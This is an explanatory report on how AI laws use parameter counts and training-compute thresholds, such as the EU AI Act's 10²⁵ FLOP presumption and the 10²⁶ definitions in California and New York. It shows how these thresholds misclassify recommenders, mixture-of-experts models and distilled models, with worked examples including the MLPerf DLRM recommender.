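# How regulatory size thresholds classify recommender, mixture-of-experts and distilled AI models

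## How the size of a model is counted, and what a size threshold is for

Laws that oversee powerful AI models rarely apply to every model. Legislators have mostly chosen which models to cover by size, so a rule applies once a model's number of parameters, or the amount of computation used to train it, passes a fixed value. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of the state's governor, defines such a threshold as a simple decision rule in which a regulator compares a quantity with a value and gives more scrutiny to whoever is above it. Thresholds of this kind are older than AI regulation. American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue are exempt from some record-keeping duties under the Fair Labor Standards Act, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets get extra attention from the Federal Reserve.

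The way to count an AI model's size is less settled than the way to count a company's revenue or assets. This report uses four measures, which do not always rise together: total parameters (the numbers inside a model), active parameters, training compute, and scores on capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. A legislator's choice of measure makes little difference for an ordinary language model, but for some other models it makes a difference of a factor of a thousand or more because of how a computer uses the parameters.

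### Parameters, tokens and operations

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input. To set the parameters during training, a computer runs the model on an example, measures how wrong the output was, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. For a language model, the examples are text, which software first splits into tokens, often parts of words.

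A model combines numbers mostly by multiplying and adding them. Suppose one layer takes in three numbers and puts out two. Each output is a weighted sum of the three inputs, so the layer has 3 × 2 = 6 parameters, and running it takes six multiplications, each followed by an addition to a running total. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, so the layer takes 12 FLOP. In general, a layer from N numbers to M numbers has N × M parameters and takes 2 × N × M FLOP for each token, or two per parameter. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same count in *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models.

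FLOP here measures an amount of computation, not a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, it would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

Not every parameter takes part in a multiplication, however. Before a language model can do arithmetic on a token, it has to turn the token into numbers, so it has an embedding table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. The model reads only the row it needs. Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems*, write this lookup as the product of the table and a vector that has a 1 in the position of the wanted row and a 0 everywhere else. In practice, the computer copies the row directly from its known address instead of computing thousands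 of products with zero. Epoch AI therefore counts a table with V rows of width W as V × W parameters and 0 FLOP.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts 4 FLOP per token for each number in a table's row. In a language model with the paper's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, its context of 1,024 tokens, and rows 1,600 numbers wide, the tables for words and positions hold about 82 million parameters and use 6,400 FLOP per token. An ordinary layer with as many parameters would use 164 million. A table can therefore have a thousand times as many rows, and take up a thousand times the memory, without noticeably increasing the computation needed to run the model.

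### Six operations per parameter per token

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. A short rule gives an estimate for dense models, which use practically all their parameters on every input.

Running the model on a token is the forward pass, and it costs 2 FLOP per parameter, as above. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, contains a clean derivation for a single layer. Write the layer as y = xWᵀ, where x is the input, y the output and W the table of n parameters, and let L be the model's error. The backward pass reaches the layer with ∂L/∂y already in hand, that is, with the sensitivity of the error to each output. Two calculations follow:

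- ∂L/∂x = (∂L/∂y)W, the sensitivity of the error to each input. The layer before needs this for its own backward pass. It is a multiplication by all n parameters and costs 2n FLOP.
- ∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂y)ᵀx, the sensitivity of the error to each parameter. This takes one multiplication per parameter and one addition to a total that runs over the tokens, so another 2n FLOP.

With 2n for the forward pass, that makes 6n FLOP per token. The toy layer with six parameters costs 12 FLOP forward and 24 backward, 36 in all. Add up the layers and the tokens, and the rule is:

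training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a dense model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × (2 × 10¹¹) = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. At full speed, about 64 A100 chips would take a week to do this. Large training runs usually reach only 30 to 50% of full speed, according to Epoch AI, so finishing in a week would take roughly 130 to 210 chips.

The rule leaves out, among other things, the part of the model's attention mechanism (the operation that relates tokens to one another) that takes more computation as the text gets longer. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) finds that a fuller count is 1.12 times as high as the rule's for the version of Meta's Llama 2 language model with 7 billion parameters, and 1.20 times as high for the one with 70 billion. The factor of two between backward and forward pass is also an approximation. Marius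 Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla, writing for Epoch AI, found that the ratio can be anywhere between 1 and 3, but is close to 2 for deep networks that process many examples at a time. (The first layer's backward pass takes only half the usual work, because no earlier layer needs its input sensitivities.) Errors of this size change a model's classification only if its count is very close to a threshold.

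Counting the wrong parameters causes a larger error. Epoch AI uses the example of the translation model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The model has about 213 million parameters, about 61 million of them in two embedding tables, and it processed 7.5 billion tokens in training. A layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The rule gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸ without the embedding tables and 9.6 × 10¹⁸ with them, which is more than a third too high. Kaplan and colleagues leave embeddings out of their parameter count. The choice hardly matters for today's large language models, where the tables hold a very small share of the parameters, but in some other models they hold nearly all of them.

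### Why the measures agree for an ordinary model

In a dense model, total and active parameters are practically the same number, and that number determines training compute if developers train larger models on proportionally more text. The model above had 20 tokens per parameter. If every developer kept to that ratio, training compute would be 6 × N × 20N = 120N² for a model with N parameters, and ranking models by compute or by parameters would give the same order. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in the EU's AI Act, would then select the same models as a limit of about 290 billion parameters. In practice the agreement is only approximate, because developers use different ratios and some train small models for much longer. Heim and Koessler make the more general point that, for a given architecture and with compute well divided between size and data, training compute implies the number of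 parameters.

Benchmark scores are less closely tied to model size. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of very different sizes and found that prediction error falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow. Doubling the parameters reduces the error by about 5%, as long as data and training time are not the bottleneck. Models with lower error tend to perform better on tasks. When a developer has disclosed too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models with known compute. Epoch AI says these estimates are less accurate when models differ in design, data or training.

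That qualification creates difficulties. The discussion so far assumes a dense model that its developer trains from scratch on ordinary data.

### Recommenders, mixtures of experts and distilled models

A recommender predicts what a user will click, watch or buy, and ranks items accordingly. In the design that Naumov and colleagues published at Facebook, each categorical feature (which user, which page, which advertisement) has its own embedding table. The model reads the relevant rows and passes the numerical features through a small dense network. It then takes the dot product of every pair of resulting vectors, which reflects how well the two match, and a second small network turns these products into a probability, such as the probability of a click. One public advertising dataset that Naumov and colleagues describe has 26 categorical features, so if each feature uses one row, a prediction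 reads 26 rows however many rows the tables have. Most of the parameters are in the tables, but nearly all of the arithmetic happens outside them. *The trade-offs of model size in large recommendation models* (2022) puts the tables of one widely used benchmark model at around 100 gigabytes and all its other parameters at 10 megabytes. Mudigere, Hao and colleagues (2021) report recommenders at Meta with 12 trillion parameters.

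A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. If a model stores 100 billion parameters but uses 10 billion per token, training it on a given text takes about as much compute as training a dense model with 10 billion parameters. Epoch AI's instructions are to count only the active experts. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) relies on this equivalence to compare four designs fairly. All four have the same number of active parameters, and therefore use the same compute for the same number of tokens, however many parameters they store. An idle expert still differs somewhat from an unread row in a table, because it performs multiplications whenever the router selects it, and different tokens train different experts over a training run. The stored total is therefore relevant to what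 the model can do but overstates the compute it uses, which makes it hard to describe the model's size with a single number.

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The teacher answers many questions, and the developer trains the student to give the same answers. The student is often an ordinary dense model. It has few parameters by any count, and the rule of six gives a low figure for its training compute. The rule leaves out the compute that went into the teacher, without which the training data would not exist. The California Report lists distillation among the practices that complicate compute accounting. If the distillation went well, benchmark scores may be the only one of the four measures that reflects it.

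Some invented but realistic numbers show the spread. The dense model is the one from the worked example, and all the compute figures come from applying the rule of six to active parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training data | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense language model | 10 billion | 10 billion | 200 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Mixture-of-experts language model | 100 billion | 10 billion | 200 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²² |
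| Recommender | 1 trillion | 100 million | 100 billion examples | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Distilled language model | 1 billion | 1 billion | 200 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²¹ |

The recommender has the most total parameters of these models, 100 times as many as the dense model, but it took the least compute to train. The dense model took 200 times as much. The distilled model has the fewest total parameters, but with a good enough teacher it might beat the dense model on a benchmark.

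### What a trigger does

A trigger is the measured condition that brings a model or a company under a rule. Even defenders of compute thresholds do not think a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁵ operations. Heim and Koessler consider training compute the best measure currently available for the purpose, because more compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater risk. None of these links is perfect, so they call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk". The connection between training compute and risk may have weakened since they wrote. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the compute of the first, large training run as an example of a proxy that can go wrong, because reinforcement learning (a later stage of training) and the computing power a model uses while answering have both grown in importance.

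Regulators use training compute, a crude proxy, largely because of timing. A developer can estimate it before training begins, since the budget depends on it. Benchmark results exist only once there is a model to test, and the number of users is known only after release. The California Report points out that a rule about how to handle training data is hard to impose on developers who learn only after release that it covers them. Cost also matters, as does the ability to check. A company that rents out chips can confirm, without seeing the model, how much computing a customer did.

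So the trigger serves to select models for a closer look. Heim and Koessler compare it to the first step of an ecological risk assessment in the United States, where officials check whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration and carry out the thorough assessment only if it does. A crude measure can justify light duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model, but burdensome and lasting duties should wait for the test results.

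Researchers disagree about whether compute is good enough even as a filter. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds three camps in the literature: those who favour compute thresholds if legislators design them well, those who would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and those who would accept them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk. Much of this disagreement is about how many models the filter would misclassify, which cannot be settled without first defining what counts as a misclassification.

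### Wrongly included and wrongly missed

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a legal definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that need no regulation given the regulation's own objective, and under-inclusive if it omits cases that it should cover. He gives the example of game-playing programs, which many definitions of AI include although they need no oversight. His example of under-inclusion is a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, which would not count as AI if AI were defined as software that achieves its goals. Likewise, a trigger wrongly includes any model it catches that is outside the rule's purpose, and wrongly misses any model within that purpose that it does not catch.

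Both errors depend on the threshold's purpose. For the four models in the table, we assume that all three language models could give someone useful help in making a weapon, and that only the recommender decides what people see on a website. We can then compare two triggers under two purposes.

| Trigger | Models caught | Errors if the purpose is to limit weapons knowledge | Errors if the purpose is to oversee what people are shown |
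|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 billion total parameters | Mixture-of-experts, recommender | Recommender wrongly included; dense and distilled wrongly missed | Mixture-of-experts wrongly included |
| More than 10²² FLOP of training compute | Dense, mixture-of-experts | Distilled wrongly missed | Dense and mixture-of-experts wrongly included; recommender wrongly missed |

The recommender predicts the probability of clicks and cannot explain chemistry. It should therefore be out of scope under the first purpose, even with a trillion parameters, but it is exactly what the rule is meant to cover under the second. The model and the trigger are the same in both columns.

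A regulator can correct these errors by changing a threshold's value only if the measure ranks models in the right order for the rule's purpose. If the rule is about weapons knowledge, lowering the compute threshold to 10²¹ includes all three language models and still excludes the recommender. No threshold on total parameters can do this, because one low enough to include the distilled model also includes the recommender. If the rule is about what people are shown, a threshold of 500 billion total parameters isolates the recommender, but no compute threshold can, because the recommender ranks lowest on compute. The same limit applies with thousands of real models, though the results are much messier. A compute threshold of 10²¹, for example, would cover a great many harmless models.

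Legislators also have to state the purpose as a harm to prevent or a goal to achieve. If they say only that a rule is for large models, every model above the threshold belongs there by definition, and the threshold can't misclassify anything. The California Report recommends choosing a measure that fits the intent: head count or revenue to spare young companies, test results to prevent the misuse of particular capabilities, and some measure of impact to prevent large-scale disruption. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses something like an impact measure for online platforms. It places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, a threshold that doesn't depend on parameters or operations.

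Wrongly missing a model can be harder to correct than wrongly including one. A wrongly included model is examined further, and if the law allows it, the developer can shed the duties by showing that the model is harmless. A missed model is not examined again unless the law gives the regulator another way to bring it in. This is a reason to set a first filter low, but the reason weakens as the duties get heavier, because every wrongly included developer has to meet them until someone decides otherwise.

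## The measures that laws and bills use

Lawmakers in the EU and the United States use training compute more often than any other measure of size, with thresholds between 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP. They also use parameter counts, mostly in definitions. Thresholds differ in legal effect as well as value. A threshold in a definition determines which models the law covers, and excludes any model below it. Other thresholds create a presumption that holds until the developer disproves it. Elsewhere, the number is one of several factors that an official has to weigh.

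The table is current as of December 2026. Besides statutes, it includes the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission will apply the AI Act. It also includes a bill before Congress, H.R. 8094, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026).

| Instrument | Status | Measure and value | Legal effect |
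|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, recital 98 | In force | At least 1 billion parameters | Guide to the meaning of "general-purpose AI model" |
| European Commission guidelines | In use, not binding | More than 10²³ FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Indication that a model is general-purpose |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, and so of systemic risk |
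| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | In force | Parameters, compute and five other factors; no minimum for parameters or compute | Factors for a Commission decision |
| California, SB 53 | In force | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Definition of a frontier model |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Enacted | More than 10²⁶ operations | Definition of a frontier model |
| H.R. 8094 | Bill, March 2026 | Generally at least 1 billion parameters, plus any one of four triggers, including 10²⁶ operations | Definition, then alternative triggers |
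| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | At least tens of billions of parameters; more than 10²⁶ operations | Definition, then a duty to report |

### From a billion parameters to 10²³ FLOP

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose AI models. Every provider, meaning any company that places such a model on the EU market, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model also has systemic risk, the provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

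For the lower tier, the binding text describes a general-purpose model by its generality and the wide range of tasks it can perform, but gives no number. The number comes from recital 98, under which a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision. (In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a model learns to predict the next word of a text.) Recitals explain a law and help courts interpret it, but are not themselves binding.

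The European Commission's guidelines convert this parameter count into a compute figure, 10²³ FLOP. The Commission reasons that compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples, so a single threshold can replace two. It also says that developers typically use roughly this much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

How closely the compute figure matches the recital's billion parameters depends on how much data counts as large. By the rule of six, a dense model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used earlier, the same model would use only 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 800 times less, and a model would need about 29 billion parameters to reach 10²³. The two figures therefore match only for small models with very long training runs. All three language models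 in the earlier example have at least a billion parameters, but the most compute any of them used is about an eighth of 10²³ FLOP.

The Commission proposed a lower threshold in its public consultation. It raised the value because several of the small models among its reference examples came from academic groups and non-profits doing research, and it considered these unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. The threshold is only indicative, so a system that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, while an unusually versatile model below 10²³ FLOP can be. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

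### The presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP

The binding text does set a number for the upper tier. A general-purpose model belongs in that tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model passes the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before a large training run begins and to keep monitoring it afterwards. The provider reports the total to two significant digits. If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and impose a fine.

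A provider who thinks the presumption is wrong can submit arguments with the notification. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the arguments must call the presumption manifestly into question. The provider can do this most directly by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, using benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them. The Commission strongly advises providers to include any other information relevant to capability, such as the architecture, the number of parameters and the training techniques. Providers can therefore use benchmarks and parameter counts at this stage to correct a classification based on compute alone.

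Safety measures do not help a provider's rebuttal because, in the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are there to manage. The model stays in the upper tier, and the provider can use the safeguards to fulfil its duties. Those duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments and end only if it accepts them. Even then, the provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

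The Commission also treats "the most advanced models" as a level of capability that changes over time. As the best models improve, providers should find it easier to rebut the presumption for a new model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because such a model will be further behind the best. But the compute threshold stays fixed, so more and more providers would have to rebut the presumption separately for each model.

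### Annex XIII

Below 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission can still put a general-purpose model in the upper tier if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. It can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it has to take into account:

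- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens;
- training compute, in FLOP or through related quantities such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output (such as text, images or biological sequences) and the state of the art for each;
- benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it adapts to new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use;
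- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
- the number of registered end users.

The annex does not weight these factors, and its only number concerns business users. A distilled model could therefore qualify on its benchmark results or its reach, despite its small size. This lets the Commission designate models that a compute threshold misses, provided that someone notices them. The provider of a model designated this way must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

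The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems and adds new prohibitions, but leaves Article 51 and Annex XIII unchanged. The Commission can still change the compute threshold by delegated act, which it adopts by itself. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months.

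### Definitions at 10²⁶ operations

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident in which a model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general outputs and a wide range of possible tasks) trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model intending to use that much compute. The heavier duties apply only if the company and its affiliates also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

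New York's RAISE Act has the same compute threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also required the compute to have cost more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that bring it close to California's law.

These are definitions, so a developer has no presumption to rebut, and no state official can designate a model below the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available language model from Meta, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the rule of six and 4.06 × 10²⁵ with a more detailed count. Both figures are well above the threshold for the EU's presumption but well below the one in California's definition.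 If tests showed that a model of this size could help someone build a biological weapon, the Commission could respond under an existing procedure, but California would have to change its statute. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and can recommend changes, which the legislature then has to pass. The advantage of a fixed definition is that a developer in California can tell from its own records whether the law applies.

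H.R. 8094, which three members of the House introduced in March 2026, combines more measures than any of these laws. It would require companies to publish information about their foundation models, and it defines a foundation model partly by size, as one that "generally" has at least a billion parameters. The word makes the number a typical feature and not a strict minimum. A company would then be covered if its model meets any one of four conditions:

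- it performs well at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, public health, civil rights or certain other interests, or someone could easily modify it to do so;
- it has more than 10 million monthly users;
- people download it more than 10 million times a month;
- training it took more than 10²⁶ operations.

A model needs to meet only one of the conditions, so a popular chatbot with a few billion parameters would be covered even if its training compute was a thousandth of the threshold. The bill exempts fully open-source models. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could update the numbers by regulation. The provision granting that power refers to a number of "monthly output instances" in the first condition, but that condition contains no such number. The drafters probably replaced a usage test with a capability test late in the drafting.

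Much of the bill's definition comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with, among other things, at least tens of billions of parameters and high performance on dangerous tasks. Until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions, companies had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Biden administration had also used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls from its last days in office. The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

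### No law counts active parameters

Recital 98, Annex XIII, H.R. 8094 and the revoked executive order all refer simply to parameters, not active parameters, which most naturally means the total number that a model stores. For the mixture-of-experts model in the earlier example, that would be 100 billion, not the 10 billion it uses for each token. An official applying Annex XIII could presumably consider both numbers, since its list of factors is broad, but the annex does not require this.

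Active parameters affect the classification indirectly, through compute. Erben and colleagues advise regulators to use them in the rule of six, as Epoch AI does. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore look much larger by parameter count than by compute, even within the same law.

### How many models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP

EU legislators agreed on the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in December 2023. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) lists Google's Gemini Ultra as the largest model of that year, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's threshold was a fifth of that figure, while the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's executive order was twice that figure and so applied only to future models. By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and two exceeded 10²⁶.

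Kumar and Manning also forecast how these numbers would grow. They projected the world's total compute for AI, with a median growth rate of 4.1 times a year, and assumed that developers would spend 40% of it on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. Then they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In those years, models ten times as large received roughly ten times as much compute in total. The results for the end of 2028 are:

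| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

If the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP grew at a steady rate from April 2025 to the median forecast, it would be about 65 now, or roughly 50 or 85 at the ends of the forecast's interval. This interpolation may be low because the forecast is based on a database of notable models, which leaves out many less prominent ones. Kumar and Manning warn that this pushes their medians down.

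The number of models that the AI Act covers differs from the number above the threshold, because some of those models are available only outside the EU and some image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. Companies that substantially modify someone else's model can also have duties under the Act, but the forecast does not include them.

### Whether to raise the threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. They argue that 10²⁵ covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. Their forecasts for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. They are concerned partly about staffing, since the Commission could hardly examine hundreds of models thoroughly. Their study is independent advice, not the Commission's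 position.

Raising the threshold once would not keep the number of covered models down for long. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a limit of 10²⁶ would still cover 81 models by the end of 2028, about half as many as the present limit would. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grows four to five times a year, so the typical model's compute rises tenfold in about a year and a half. They therefore suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, or tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. Kumar and Manning find that a relative threshold would cover a much more stable number of models, with a median of 14 to 16 new ones a year from 2025 to 2028. However, developers could not be sure in advance where the threshold would be, and a leading company could move it by choosing what to disclose.

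Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose, which Erben and colleagues leave open. If the Commission mainly wants early notice of new capabilities, the threshold should rise with the largest models. If it wants to oversee every model that has reached a certain level of capability, the threshold should fall, because better algorithms let developers reach that level with less compute each year. The Act's definition fits the aim of early notice better, because it compares models to the most advanced ones. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen remains as dangerous after a better one appears, unless defences improve, which Erben and colleagues expect in some cases. A regulator's shortage of staff is a practical reason for a higher threshold, but it does not show that the models below it are safe.

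France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to inform the member states of its intentions in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question out of the wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

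The Commission has moved slowly since then. In February 2026, Simmons & Simmons' law firm newsletter *AI View* (2026) summarised press reports of an internal Commission plan that tentatively scheduled for 2026 a delegated act that might revise the threshold. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the same plan postponed further work on the criteria for designating models. That delay matters for the threshold as well, because raising it would leave more models to the designation procedure. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens more models were due to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months and that the Commission had still not committed to a change. No delegated act appears to have followed by early December. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began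 on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), but the presumption it now enforces is still the one from 2023.

A similar argument has started in the United States. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that on 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. He pointed out that leading models now use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times as much, and argued that compliance costs would fall hardest on small developers and so favour the established laboratories. By his figure, the proposed European threshold of 10²⁶ would be a tenth of what leading models use today, so it would cover models further below the leading ones than 10²⁵ did in 2023. A legislator can meet the objection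 about small developers without changing the compute threshold, by limiting the costly duties to companies with large revenues, as California did.

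## Total parameter count and recommender embedding tables

Training compute has become the usual measure of size in law, but recital 98 of the EU's AI Act and H.R. 8094 still refer to a billion parameters. A model's total parameter count is the number of entries in all its arrays of numbers learned during training (its tables and layers), whether or not a given input uses them. A layer usually has one constant for each of its M outputs, in addition to the N × M parameters counted earlier. If two parts of a model share an array, it counts once. The temporary values that software keeps for each parameter during training don't count.

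The total parameter count doesn't depend on how precisely each parameter is stored. A model with 25 billion parameters takes up 100 GB at four bytes per parameter and 50 GB at two, so published sizes in gigabytes for the same model can differ by a factor of two.

### The case for counting parameters

The best argument for using total parameter count is that anyone who has a model's weights, the file with its trained parameters, can check the count in seconds. An auditor can't work out training compute from the weights alone. For example, they can't tell whether the developer trained a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens or 20 trillion, a hundredfold difference in compute. The advantage of parameter count is smaller when the weights aren't public, because the regulator has to obtain them or rely on the developer's word.

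Even someone who has the model file must decide what counts as part of the model. In a reference program from MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf tests of AI hardware, CPUs look up rows in a one-terabyte table while GPUs run the rest of the model. Because the table sits in separate memory, it resembles a database. The definition above includes it because training sets its entries, but a statute that refers only to "parameters" leaves it unclear whether the table counts.

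Developers also know the parameter count before training starts, because they have to fix the size of every array by then, whereas they can only estimate training compute. This is true of recommenders too, but companies often add rows to the embedding tables later as new users and products arrive. The total can then rise month after month although the model is doing the same job.

The remaining argument is that larger models have tended to be more capable. The evidence comes mainly from language models, and Kaplan and colleagues left embedding tables out of model size when they measured how prediction error falls as size grows. A legislator who applies their finding to total parameters is extending it to embedding parameters, which make up almost all of a recommender.

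### From a category to a click prediction

Naumov and colleagues called their design DLRM, for deep learning recommendation model. It has been part of MLPerf since 2020, with training data from the advertising company Criteo. (MLPerf measures how fast hardware trains or runs a model, not how capable the model is.) According to MLCommons, the data cover four billion interactions between users and items over 24 days. Each record has 13 numerical features, 26 categorical ones, and a label for whether the user clicked. A prediction follows the design outlined earlier, here with the model's own dimensions:

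1. The model takes the logarithm of each numerical feature and passes the 13 results through three small layers, which turn them into a vector of 128 numbers.
2. For each categorical feature, the model copies the matching row, which also has 128 numbers. If a feature has several values at once, such as the last hundred pages a user visited, the model adds their rows together.
3. The model now has 27 vectors of equal length. It takes the dot product of every pair, which makes 27 × 26 / 2 = 351 products.
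4. A second small network receives these products and the vector from the first step. It reduces them to a single number, and a fixed function converts that number into a probability between 0 and 1.

A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose each row had only two numbers, the first reflecting an interest in sport and the second an interest in cooking. A user with the row (3, 0) and an advertisement for running shoes with the row (2, 1) have a dot product of 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6. The same user and an advertisement for saucepans with the row (0, 4) have a dot product of 0. Training starts from arbitrary rows and adjusts them until the dot products help to predict clicks, so nobody assigns these meanings. Naumov and colleagues took the idea from matrix factorisation, an older method that approximates a large grid of ratings with one vector per user and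 one per product.

Each training example updates the parameters of both small networks, but in the tables it updates only the rows the model read for that example. The row for a rare value may therefore receive only a few updates during training.

### The MLPerf recommender in numbers

A later version of the MLPerf model replaces the dot products with a cross network, three layers that combine features using trainable weights. AMD's *Recommendation Systems with DLRM* (2026), a guide for programmers, lists its dimensions. The 26 tables have 204,184,588 rows between them. The smallest has three rows, and each of the five largest has exactly 40 million. With 128 numbers per row and the listed layer widths, the parameters divide as follows:

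| Part of the model | Parameters | Share of total | Parameters used per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 embedding tables | 26.14 billion | 99.94% | 27,392 |
| Layers for numerical features | 171,000 | 0.0007% | All |
| Cross network | 10.6 million | 0.04% | All |
| Output network | 5.2 million | 0.02% | All |

The layers together have about 16 million parameters, 0.06% of the total. For each example the model reads 214 rows, about one in a million of the numbers in its tables. The original version's dense part is even smaller, at 10 MB. That is about 2.5 million parameters at four bytes each, which is consistent with MLCommons' figure of roughly 5 million FLOP per prediction, or two FLOP per parameter.

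This model has enough parameters to meet every size threshold described so far. It has 26 billion, well above the one-billion threshold in recital 98 and H.R. 8094. It also meets the "tens of billions" minimum in the revoked Executive Order 14110, if 26 billion is enough to qualify. Without its embedding tables, it would have only about one-sixtieth of the parameters needed to reach one billion.

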